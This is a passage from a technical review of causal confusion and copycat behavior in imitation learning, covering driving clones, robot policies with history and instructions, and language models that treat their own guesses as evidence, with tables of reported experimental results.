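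min over E and F, max over D, of: error of F(e) + λ × KL − α × error of D(e, aₜ) in recovering aₜ₋₁.

The middle term penalizes the encoder for each bit of information it passes on, which discourages it from keeping other unneeded details. λ and α weight the two additional terms. The table shows average reward per episode.

| Robot | Clone with one observation | Clone with two | Clone with two and the remedy | Expert |
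|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

The second observation helped on five of the six robots even though it made copying possible. So a clone can be causally confused and still perform better with the extra information than without it, and experimenters who only check whether history lowers performance will miss such cases.

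On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the information penalty had about ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's held-out actions (0.0095 against 0.0009), but it earned a reward of 683, more than twice the plain clone's. De Haan's search couldn't handle Ant and Humanoid, which have too many inputs. On the other four robots, it did worse than the plain two-observation clone, even with 100 episodes of practice.

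The adversarial method needs neither practice nor an expert to consult, but it did not significantly improve clones that received images instead of joint positions. This matters for driving, because most driving clones receive images.

### Learning where people look

For images, a record of where the expert looks can provide some of the missing information. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. They turned the gaze points for each image, along with those from shortly before and after, into a soft mask over the image. Training penalizes the clone if the activity in its last image-processing layer doesn't match the mask. The clone needs gaze data only during training.

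Averaged over the 15 Atari games, gaze training raised scores over plain cloning by 13.0% on the normal screens and by 27.1% on screens that showed the previous action as a numeral. The larger gain with the numeral is consistent with gaze steering the clone away from irrelevant parts of the screen. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained clone with the numeral still scored lower than a plain clone without it. In CARLA, gaze training raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% under unfamiliar combinations of weather and lighting.

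The team says the method isn't designed for copycat behavior that arises over time. Gaze shows which part of an image matters. But when a clone sees several frames, the movement of the player's own paddle can reveal the last action, and players have good reason to watch the paddle.

### Changing the destination

Developers often test driving clones by comparing their predicted path with the path a human driver took. In such tests, even a simple network that knows the car's own motion can beat elaborate systems, because cars mostly continue as they were going. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, therefore built a test in which the planner drives the car and has to respond to the results of its own driving. The test uses recordings of real traffic from the self-driving company Waymo. The planner has learned to predict the next eight seconds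 from one second of motion and a map.

The test has 3,888 original scenes. The team gave many of them additional destinations, such as a left turn where the recorded driver went straight, which brought the total to about 9,096. The car has to come within 2 meters of its destination.

| Planner | Arrives, original scenes | Arrives, with added destinations | Collides, with added destinations | Leaves the road, with added destinations |
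|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.0% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% |
| Imitation, using the predicted path that ends nearest the destination | – | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 58.0% | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% |

The planner in the first row has no information about the destination, so its fall from 51.0% to 20.6% does not by itself show a failure to adapt. It reached about 1,980 of the original destinations and about 1,870 in the larger set. If the larger set includes all the original destinations, the planner reached almost none of the new ones, as one would expect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and added the second row for this reason. The planner in that row can still choose only among six paths that it predicts are likely.

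The benchmark shows that the planner rarely proposes anything that drivers in similar positions wouldn't have done. This is a weakness, but it doesn't establish that the planner copies its previous actions. Showing that would require a test in which the planner is given its destination and still drives on in the old direction. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the destination, reduced the share of cars that got stuck from 44.7% to 1.3%, but many of the cars that now moved ended up off the road or in collisions.

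### Causes or coverage

The argument by Spencer and colleagues that causal confusion is only distribution shift rests on a formal test. A situation s and an action a are unconfounded if

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s),

which means that the expert would respond in the same way whether someone set up the situation or it came about naturally. In de Haan's experiments this holds, because the clone's input contains everything that guides the expert.

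Recordings show how the expert would act if someone set the whole input, but not always how the expert would act if someone changed one part of it. Drivers are nearly always braking in pictures where the brake light is on, but they would brake no more often than usual if someone switched the light on by hand. De Haan's team was concerned with single features and Spencer's team with complete situations, and each is right about its own case. They disagree about whether to look for the features that don't influence the expert and remove them, or to leave the input alone and correct the mismatch between the recordings and the situations that the clone meets.

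Spencer's team proposes a correction that uses a simulator. One runs the clone in the simulator to find out which situations it gets into, and then weights each recorded example by

(how often the clone meets the situation) / (how often the expert met it).

Suppose that pictures with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light still off make up 1 in 1,000 of the recordings. A clone that waits for the light might spend half its time in such situations, so each of these pictures would count 500 times. The rule "brake when the light is on" would then produce a large training loss, and the clone would learn to drop it without any analysis of what causes what.

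This works only if the expert was in each of these situations at least occasionally, so that the ratio never exceeds some number C. Let T be the number of steps, ε the clone's error rate on the recordings and u the largest loss from a single mistake. Plain cloning then loses at most TCuε compared with the expert. With reweighting, the bound is Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the reweighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. If the recordings leave out some situations entirely, C is infinite and training may require an expert who can be consulted. The easiest case is when the model can represent the expert exactly, and plain cloning with enough data is then sufficient.

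Spencer and colleagues think that the usual test tasks belong to this easiest case. With 25 recordings per task, their plain clones came close to the expert on most of seven standard tasks, scoring 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan's team, had found cloning weak, and they report reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. However, the results on the seven standard tasks are weak evidence against de Haan, because his team's clones also did well when they couldn't see the previous action.

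The success of GAIL and DAgger supports Spencer's side, since both reduce the fault by training on the learner's own behavior, and neither identifies causes. The inertia problem also supports it, because a car's speed is a real cause of how a driver uses the throttle. Codevilla's expert adjusted the throttle to hold a steady speed, but the clone gave speed too much weight when the car was stopped. A search for irrelevant inputs would either keep speed as an input, which would leave the fault in place, or remove it, which would leave the car unable to control its speed.

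On the other hand, the causal account lets an engineer identify suspect inputs before running the clone, because they are the ones that the expert's own actions produced. The concept of "distribution shift" doesn't help to identify them. Codevilla's finding that more data brought more inertia also counts against the advice to collect as much data as possible. The finding is compatible with Spencer's theory, because the additional hours may have covered few new situations, but nobody could have used the theory to predict it without measuring that coverage. The causal account therefore seems more useful for predicting the fault, and the statistical one for repairing it.

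### One fault or two

The other dispute is about how copycat behavior relates to self-delusion. Swamy and colleagues use "latching" for both, while Vuorio and colleagues treat self-delusion as a separate problem that requires a hidden variable. Pfrommer and colleagues also separate the two, distinguishing irrelevant features that the clone can see from influences that only the expert perceives, such as another driver's honking when the clone has only cameras.

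The two faults are different, since each can occur without the conditions for the other. In MountainCar, the clone sees the car's position and speed, which is all the expert uses, so the expert's past actions give it no hidden information to infer. Yet the clone that also saw the previous action still failed. In the bandit simulations by Swamy and colleagues, the learner calculated exact probabilities, so it couldn't have picked up a shortcut from limited data, but in the failing settings it still kept choosing one arm indefinitely.

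The two faults are therefore distinct, but a single car can have both, and either can keep it standing still for 8 seconds. The expert in Codevilla's experiments knew the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians, while the clone had one camera. A stationary car in the recordings was therefore real evidence of a reason to stop, possibly one outside the camera's view. The clone is self-deluded if it stops by mistake and infers an unseen obstacle from its own standstill. It is causally confused if the road is visibly clear and it stays put because slow cars in the recordings didn't accelerate.

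Changing the conditions could separate the two, since the theory predicts different results.

| Change | Effect on causal confusion | Effect on self-delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Show the clone everything that guided the expert | Can remain | Disappears |
| Add recordings that cover every situation | Shrinks | Remains |
| Hide the clone's past actions | Shrinks, if the clone can't recover them | The clone may be unable to interpret what it observes |
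| Ask the expert about situations that the clone reached | Shrinks | Shrinks |

The last row explains why a success for DAgger, which several of these papers report, can't show which fault it repaired.

The first change would be the most informative for driving, and it's feasible in a simulator because the experimenter can give the clone the same list of positions that the expert used. If the stopped cars then started moving, the clone had been using its own behavior as evidence of hazards. None of the driving experiments described here made that comparison, so it's unknown how much of the inertia problem is self-delusion.

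## Evidence from robots with memory and language instructions

Most robot policies choose each movement from only the current camera images or a few recent ones, partly because longer histories have often made them worse, as they did for the driving clones. But a robot that has to put exactly two scoops into a bowl has to keep track of how many it has already put in, and the current image may not show that. In 2025 and 2026, several teams investigated why longer histories make policies worse. Others tested whether policies act on the written instructions they receive. In most of these experiments, the robot's input contains what it needs to choose the right action, so the failures are more like the brake light example than the menu example.

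### Policies that copy too little

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, checked whether robot policies still copy their previous actions. They compared regression policies, which output a single best guess for the next movement, with diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into a movement through a series of small corrections. A diffusion policy can therefore produce any of several movements that experts made in the same situation.

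The team ran each policy and trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it. They then measured the network's squared error on further runs, and did the same for the expert's recordings. The action predictability ratio is

(error on the expert's actions) / (error on the policy's actions).

A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's are from the expert's own previous actions, which indicates copycat behavior. The Hopper clone in the original copycat experiments had a ratio of about 8, though that was measured with nine previous actions instead of one.

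On three simulated tasks, the regression policies had ratios above 1, as expected. But the diffusion policies had ratios roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the expert's, even though they received a long history of observations. Torne and colleagues concluded that these policies make too little use of the past.

Some dependence on past actions is useful because people demonstrate the same task in different ways. An operator may reach around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a policy that has started left should continue left. The policy can rely on its own past action here because the operator's preference affects only the movements and is unrelated to the state of the world. The conditional policy is therefore better in this case than the interventional one, which would repeatedly choose between left and right.

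The ratio describes how a policy moves but not why. A policy that ignored the past would have a low ratio, but so would one that used the past badly and moved jerkily as a result.

The team's remedy, past-token prediction, requires the policy to output its past actions along with the next ones. The policy has to infer those past actions from past observations, because its input doesn't include them. The original copycat experiments used the opposite remedy, adversarially training a network to discard the previous action. When the policy had to predict 16 time steps of actions, its predictability ratio came close to the expert's. The policy can also produce several candidate plans while running, and the software picks the one whose predicted past actions best match what the robot did. Choosing plans this way raised success by about 5%.

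On two long simulated tasks that require memory, policies with no history and policies with plain history both succeeded less than 30% of the time, while policies with past-token prediction almost always succeeded. On four tasks with real robot arms, such as moving exactly two scoops, policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with plain history almost never succeeded on three of the four.

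On the real robots, the two kinds of policy also failed in different ways. Policies without history replaced the wrong mug or miscounted the scoops, while policies with plain history missed their grasps and put objects down inaccurately. The missed grasps and inaccurate placements are hard to explain as failures to remember.

### Histories that no recording contains

*BPP* attributes the problem to training data that covers too few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. If each second could go in three ways, there would be about 3.5 billion possible histories of twenty seconds. Operators mostly record the few in which everything goes well, so a robot that makes a mistake soon has a history unlike any in its training data.

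In one of the team's simulated tasks, a robot arm has to enter the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons, whose positions change between episodes. The current image doesn't show how many digits the robot has entered, so after pressing 1, it has to remember whether this was the first, second, third or fourth time.

To find out whether a policy keeps count, the team trained a classifier to estimate the number of pressed buttons from the policy's internal features. They compared policies trained to predict 10 future actions at a time with policies trained to predict 50. On expert recordings, the classifier worked well for both. When the policies controlled the robot, the classifier's performance worsened by a factor of 7.2 for the 10-action policies, almost to chance, and by a factor of 2.9 for the 50-action policies.

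The policies with short sequences also entered the password correctly much less often. But sequence length hardly mattered for policies that received the true count as an input, so short sequences hurt only when the policy had to extract the count from history. A policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better than one trained to predict 10, even when it carried out only 10 before predicting again. The benefit therefore comes largely from learning to predict longer sequences, and not just from acting for longer between observations. A likely reason is that the last movement predicts the next one well, but not where the arm should be 50 steps later.

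The team then trained the network that processes the images to also predict the true number of buttons pressed so far, which is the information the task requires. This improved its accuracy on new expert recordings. But when the policy controlled the robot, accuracy was 18%, compared with 86% without the extra training, and success in the task fell from 56% to 19%.

Self-delusion is an unlikely explanation, because the password never changes and the images show every press. More probably, the recordings contain cues that match the count only while everything goes well. If the expert types at a steady pace, for example, the network can use elapsed time instead of counting. Training the network harder to get the count right on such recordings could strengthen its reliance on these cues.

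The team concludes that the bottleneck is the coverage of the recordings, not the network's design or its training objective. The experiment is good evidence that even a correct and relevant objective can fail when the recordings are too uniform, but it doesn't show that every such objective will fail.

### Keeping only the moments that matter

The team's remedy leaves the recordings alone and shortens the history. Someone first defines the events that matter in a task, such as the press of a button or a view into an open drawer. On the real robots, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then checks once a second whether such an event is happening. Let φ(t) be 1 if it answers yes at time t and 0 if it answers no. The software keeps the image from every t for which

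φ(t) = 1 and φ(t − 1) = 0,

so an event that lasts several seconds leaves only one image. The policy receives these keyframes along with the current images. If a robot fails three times to get a spoonful of sugar into a cup and then succeeds, it has about the same keyframes as an expert who succeeded at once. The vision-language model takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, so during training the team hid any keyframe less than 3 seconds old.

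They compared four policies on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Task | Current images only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks, on average | 14.4 | 12.8 | 31.8 | 53.6 |
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
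| Replace one mug with another | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack of pieces | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

With plain history, the robot sometimes made the dropping movement over the bowl with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after already succeeding. The team describes this as replaying the demonstrations regardless of what the cameras show.

Past-token prediction helped where past movements show how far the task has progressed, as with the stack. It didn't help with the drawers, where the arm pulls away the same way whether it has found a drawer empty or failed to open it. Most of the keyframe policy's failures came from situations missing from the recordings, such as dropping the key inside a drawer.

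If the coverage explanation is right, plain history should work with enough demonstrations. On the mug task, it eventually matched keyframes, although the first additional demonstrations made it worse. Keyframes need less data, but a person has to decide in advance which events matter, and so supplies some of the causal knowledge that the policy failed to learn.

### More recordings and better networks

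Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, varying the history length, the amount of data and the network design. They found that using plain history is less fragile than earlier work had suggested.

Two of their simulated tasks measure memory separately from handling. A block starts on the left or the right, and the robot has to move it to the middle, withdraw, and then return it to the side it came from. The team measured handling by how often the robot returned the block to either side, and memory by how many of those returns were to the correct side.

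With only 24 demonstrations of pushing the block, policies with long histories often failed to return it, but when they did, they usually chose the correct side. With 48 or more demonstrations, they did well on both measures. When the robot picked up the block instead of pushing it, 12 demonstrations were enough for reasonable results, probably because a grip that is a centimeter off still holds. So the policies had retained the relevant fact from the past, but the long history made them worse at handling the block.

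On a third task, with few demonstrations and one of the common network designs, longer histories reduced the error on held-out expert recordings but also lowered the success rate. The Grand Theft Auto clones that were given their own past path showed the same combination. Agarwal and colleagues take this combination as a sign of distribution shift, though they trained each policy only once and warn that the results are noisy.

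Their experiments also weaken the case for past-token prediction. The network design that Torne and colleagues used performed badly on several tasks with long histories, even after Agarwal's team enlarged it and had it predict past actions. With a better design, predicting past actions made no consistent difference. Choosing among candidate plans didn't measurably help either. On one task, there were 176 successes in 200 runs with it, against 175 without.

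Part of Torne's gain may have come from first training the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezing it, a step meant only to save computing time. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to success on most tasks, but the *BPP* team found that it did substantial harm. The two teams also got different results on the marshmallow task. Plain history reached only 25% success in the *BPP* experiments, but Agarwal's team got high success rates with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 time steps. The teams used different robots, which may partly explain the gap.

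Too little memory can also make a robot clumsy. In the version where the robot picks up the block, a policy given only the last four time steps couldn't distinguish the way out from the way back. It kept switching between the two, and the resulting jitter moved the arm into unfamiliar positions, where it missed its grasp. Jitter like this would presumably also lower the action predictability ratio.

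Agarwal and colleagues recommend training one policy on histories of many lengths, starting with short ones, when data is scarce. This raised success to 1.25 to 2 times that of the best policy with plain long history, depending on the task.

In *Memory Without Curation*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how much history hurts performance on tasks that don't require it. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into movements. They trained it on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, six of which require memory, and ran each task 50 times. The table gives the average percentage of successful runs.

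| What the policy received | Tasks that need memory | Tasks that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Current images only | 38.7 | 65.7 |
| Current images and raw past frames | 54.0 | 43.7 |
| Current images and a compressed memory | 65.3 | 68.0 |

Raw frames helped on tasks that required them, but success fell by 22 percentage points on tasks that didn't. On a task of putting condiments into a cabinet, it fell from 72% to 32%. Getting worse with more information is the telltale sign of causal confusion, but Wu and colleagues didn't test which details of the frames caused the drop. They suggest that the frames act as distractors.

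The compressed memory summarizes past images, actions and joint positions in 256 vectors. A network first learns to reconstruct the past from these vectors and to estimate how much of the task is complete, and then trains together with the policy. On another set of nine memory tasks, this two-stage training reached 72.7% success, compared with 50.8% when the memory learned only from errors in the predicted actions. Leaving out the estimate of progress lowered success to 68.7%. An extra objective about the state of the task can therefore help, even though it backfired with the password.

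Thin coverage of the possible histories in training better explains why policies perform worse when given their history. It explains why more demonstrations help and why some policies do well on the expert's histories but badly on their own. The idea that diffusion policies neglect the past has less support, since Agarwal's policies used long histories correctly whenever they managed to handle the block. But coverage depends on more than the recordings, since a different network, longer predicted sequences or a compressed memory reduced the drop in performance without new recordings.

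### Going where the object used to be

An instruction such as "pick up the milk" should make a robot find the milk in the image and reach for it. But in the training recordings, a scene often appears with only one task, and the object named in the instruction is often in the same place. A policy can then predict the expert's movements from the scene alone, or use the instruction without looking for the object.

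Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the robot was heading even if it later dropped the object. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

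This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction led the arm there, since both were paired with the old location in training. The team therefore kept a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location for the scene's usual task, so the new instruction had hardly any effect. The related models π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, although it was now elsewhere, so the instruction did affect them, but mostly by changing which familiar location they went to.

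Because the team changed one thing at a time, these tests establish which input controlled the arm's destination. They don't show whether the models failed to find the object in the image or found it and went elsewhere. To investigate this, the team examined the models' attention weights, which set how much each part of a network's input affects how it processes another part. In π0.5, the weights from an object's name followed the object. After the team moved a wine bottle, the share of the weight on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, the weights didn't follow the bottle.

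High attention doesn't prove that a network uses what it attends to, so the team also blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the movement directly, or indirectly through the parts of the network that represent the image, which take in the object's name and pass information on to the movement. The table below shows how often the robot reached a moved object in 200 runs, under a stricter count that excludes cases where the object had landed in another task's familiar location.

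| Connections in π0.5 | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| All intact | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route disrupted only 1 of 200 reaches. Training on the recordings therefore did little to favor one route over the other, because both led to the same spot.

The blocking experiment shows that both routes affect the movement and that they push it in opposite directions when an object has moved. Zhang and colleagues say the model locates the object but a shortcut overrides this. This is reasonable, but the direct route can't be the whole problem, since the robot still missed the moved object in 136 of 200 runs with that route blocked. Blocking a connection also puts the network in a condition it never encountered in training. In π0, neither block produced any reaches, so two related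 models can make the same mistake for different internal reasons.

The team turned the two effects into a correction that requires no retraining. The model builds each movement in small steps. If v is the step it would normally take, the corrected step is

v + 5 × (v − v without the image route) − (v − v without the direct route).

The middle term strengthens the influence of the image route, and the last term removes the influence of the direct route. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the correction raised the share of runs in which the robot reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the model already had trouble matching to its name.

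An earlier method that strengthens the whole instruction can make the problem worse, because it also strengthens the remembered location. With a can of soup, the method reduced reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 runs. All these results come from simulation.

### The same recordings, different shortcuts

Whether a policy follows the wrong cue also depends on the model it is built on. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same recordings of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then gave the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other, and counted a run as a shortcut if the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle.

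The team also tested a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while the part of the network that produces these features learns to make the classifier fail. This closely resembles the original copycat experiments, where the adversary predicted the previous action instead of the task. The table gives average percentages of the crossed runs for the largest difference in camera angle.

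| Model | Did the instructed task | Took the shortcut | Did the instructed task, with scrubbing | Took the shortcut, with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 4 | 45 | 64 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 99 | 48 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 100 | 28 | 28 |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but it was still unreliable. It did the instructed task in only 10% of crossed runs, compared with 62% when the instruction and camera angle matched as in training. It was also one of the three models that followed the scene in Zhang's tests, so visual cues can still mislead it.

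The recordings were identical, so the gap between SmolVLA and π0 must come from the models themselves. Earlier training on robot movements is one factor. In a second simulator, where the background color was the cue, SmolVLA took the shortcut in none of the crossed runs, while a version whose movement-generating part hadn't had this earlier training took it in all of them. Model size and general skill with images didn't predict how well a model resisted the shortcut.

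Gerigk and colleagues also blocked attention at different depths of the networks. In early layers, information from the image pushed the planned movement towards the shortcut, and in some models information from the instruction pushed it back in later layers. After scrubbing, the instruction had more influence on the planned movement. A newly trained classifier could still identify the task from the image, so scrubbing hadn't erased the cue. The team thinks scrubbing works by keeping the image features unstable during training, which makes the instruction the more stable signal.

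They then tested scrubbing on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In the demonstrations, purple cups always went left and green cups went right. In a harder version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup went left. Each figure is a percentage of 40 crossed runs.

| Cue | Model | Did the instructed task | With scrubbing | Took the shortcut | With scrubbing |
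|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup color | SmolVLA | 77.5 | 95.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Cup color | With the older vision-language model | 57.5 | 87.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Cup color and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5 | 92.5 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Cup color and towel | With the older vision-language model | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

The changes with the towel are too large to be explained by chance in the individual runs, but the team trained only one policy for each row and condition. In the simulations, they chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its success on crossed runs, which biases those results upward. On the real robot, they reused the settings from the first simulator, so this test is less subject to that bias.

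Scrubbing requires each recording to be labeled with its task, and the team tried it only with pairs of tasks. It was also unreliable on π0.5. After one of three training runs in the first simulator, the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Average success with familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

### Lifting an empty gripper

A robot's own movement can also be the misleading cue. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to pick up objects with a real robot, then tested what it did after the gripper closed on nothing. It lifted the gripper anyway in 82% of 50 trials. This is a form of copycat behavior, because in successful demonstrations the gripper always lifts after it closes.

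Liu and colleagues explain why more demonstrations of this kind wouldn't help. The camera's view of the grip can provide information about the decision to lift or reopen the gripper only to the extent that this decision varies across the demonstrations. If every recorded closing leads to a lift, the decision doesn't vary, so a policy can predict it perfectly without looking at the grip.

The remedy adds distracting objects to the wrist-camera images in the training data, makes the instructions more detailed, and includes recordings of random or failed movement labeled with what the robot actually did. With all three changes, the robot lifted an empty gripper in 24% of trials, and its success at the main task rose from 42% to 84% of 50 cases. The added recordings alone reduced the empty lifts to 44%, whereas the distractors alone left them at 80% and the detailed instructions alone at 78%.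 Adding noise to the images or hiding parts of the input left them at 82%. This pattern supports the coverage explanation, because the added recordings are the only change that varies the robot's movements.

The empty lift could come from causal confusion or self-delusion. If the camera clearly shows the empty gripper and the policy lifts because lifting always followed closing in the recordings, it is causally confused. But operators close the gripper when they can see the object between its fingers, so in the recordings closing is also evidence of a successful grasp. If the image leaves the grip unclear and the policy treats its own closing as evidence that it has the object, it is self-deluded. Liu's trials don't show which failure occurred. A sensor that measured the force between the fingers could help distinguish them, because its signal would indicate whether the gripper was holding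 anything. A self-deluded policy trained with this signal should stop lifting an empty gripper, while a causally confused one might continue.

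## Evidence from language models that continue their own text

Language models learn mostly from text by people who knew more than they wrote down. An encyclopedia editor had the book open, and a programmer had already run the code. A model that continues such text has neither the book nor the results of running the code, and each sentence it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has to answer a question about a research paper without information about who wrote it. The model guesses that the author is Maxwell, and this guess becomes part of its input. In the training data, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the paper, so the model may infer that Maxwell really is the author and build on the claim in later sentences.

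Suppose five people are equally likely to have written a paper, and that people who name its author are right 95% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other four names. A model that reads "Maxwell" in someone else's text should raise the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper from 20% to 95%. If the model wrote "Maxwell" itself as a guess, the probability should stay at 20%, but a model that conditions on its own words as if someone else had written them will also raise it to 95%.

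Ortega and colleagues apply their formulas to a text of four words. A user writes the first word, x₁, the model writes x₂, the user writes x₃, and the model has to predict the fourth. Let θ stand for whatever human writers knew or intended that the text doesn't show. Then

Conditioning: P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

Intervening: P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

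Both formulas treat the user's words as evidence, but only the conditioning formula includes P(x₂ | θ, x₁), the probability that an informed writer would have chosen the model's word. That term has little effect if the user's words already make θ clear, for instance because the user pasted in the paper's title page.

A model that discounted all its own words equally would discard sound reasoning along with guesses. When a model does a long calculation in writing, it has good reason to rely on its earlier lines, because they contain results it couldn't have reached in one step. A guessed name, by contrast, adds no information that the model didn't already have.

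### Where the first guess comes from

Self-delusion begins once a claim is in the text, so it doesn't explain why the model made the claim instead of admitting ignorance. Leo Gao argued in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that cloning people who know more than the model teaches it to guess. Suppose the demonstrators answer obscure questions correctly and confidently. A model that doesn't know an answer can lower its training loss only by spreading its probability over plausible answers, all phrased just as confidently. "I don't know" never appears in the demonstrations, so it gets almost no probability. When the model generates text, it samples one of the confident answers.

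Conversely, if the demonstrators admit ignorance about information the model has already learned, the model learns to withhold it. When the model should say "I don't know" depends on its own knowledge, which can differ from the demonstrators' knowledge reflected in the training examples.

Gekhman and colleagues tested something close to this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts that were new to it. The model learned these more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had previously gotten right. This fits Gao's argument, although the new facts may also have interfered with the old ones in other ways.

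*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a rival account, in which pretraining produces false statements wherever a model can't tell them from true ones, and evaluations then reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points to the expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how the most widely used benchmarks are scored.

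Gao's explanation of why a model makes the first guess and the one from Kalai's team could both be true. Self-delusion is the next step, in which the model treats its guess as a fact. Guessing doesn't have to lead to this, since a student who guesses in an exam can still remember having guessed.

Leading models still vary widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test, which lets models decline to answer. The firm calculates the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining.

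The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it provides little evidence about self-delusion because it counts only the model's initial guesses. How often a model guesses need not predict whether it defends its guesses when someone objects. Detecting self-delusion would require comparing what a model does after its own wrong answer with what it does after the same wrong answer from someone else.

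### Defending the first word

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on what models do after a wrong answer. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models had to determine whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to answer, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%.

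The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. The researchers extracted such claims and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers called this hallucination snowballing, because one early mistake leads to others that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

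Someone who writes that a number isn't prime has usually found a factor. A model that treats its own "No" as such a person's answer would predict that a factor exists, so self-delusion could produce these results. A simpler habit of following "No" with an explanation could produce them too, since any explanation of a wrong answer has to contain something false. The new session also changed two things at once, by removing the first answer and asking about the false claim directly.

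Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions greatly reduced both models' error rates, to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. Many current models reason before they answer, so their first word no longer has to commit them to an answer, but a mistake in the reasoning can start the same process.

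*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compared true and false continuations of the same prompt, then copied the network's internal activations from one run into the other. Activations from a false run corrupted a true one in 87.5% of cases, while activations from a true run corrected a false one in only 33.3%. Control interventions had an effect in 10.4% to 12.5% of cases. Corrections worked better when applied for longer.

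Because the same prompt could also lead to a correct answer, the paper attributes the false answers to an early commitment that is hard to undo. It reports that the runs split at the first generated token, but this is weak evidence because identical prompts must give identical predictions until the sampled tokens differ. The difficulty of correction is better evidence, though it could also arise if the false answers were more probable than the correct ones for these prompts.

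### Errors planted in the history

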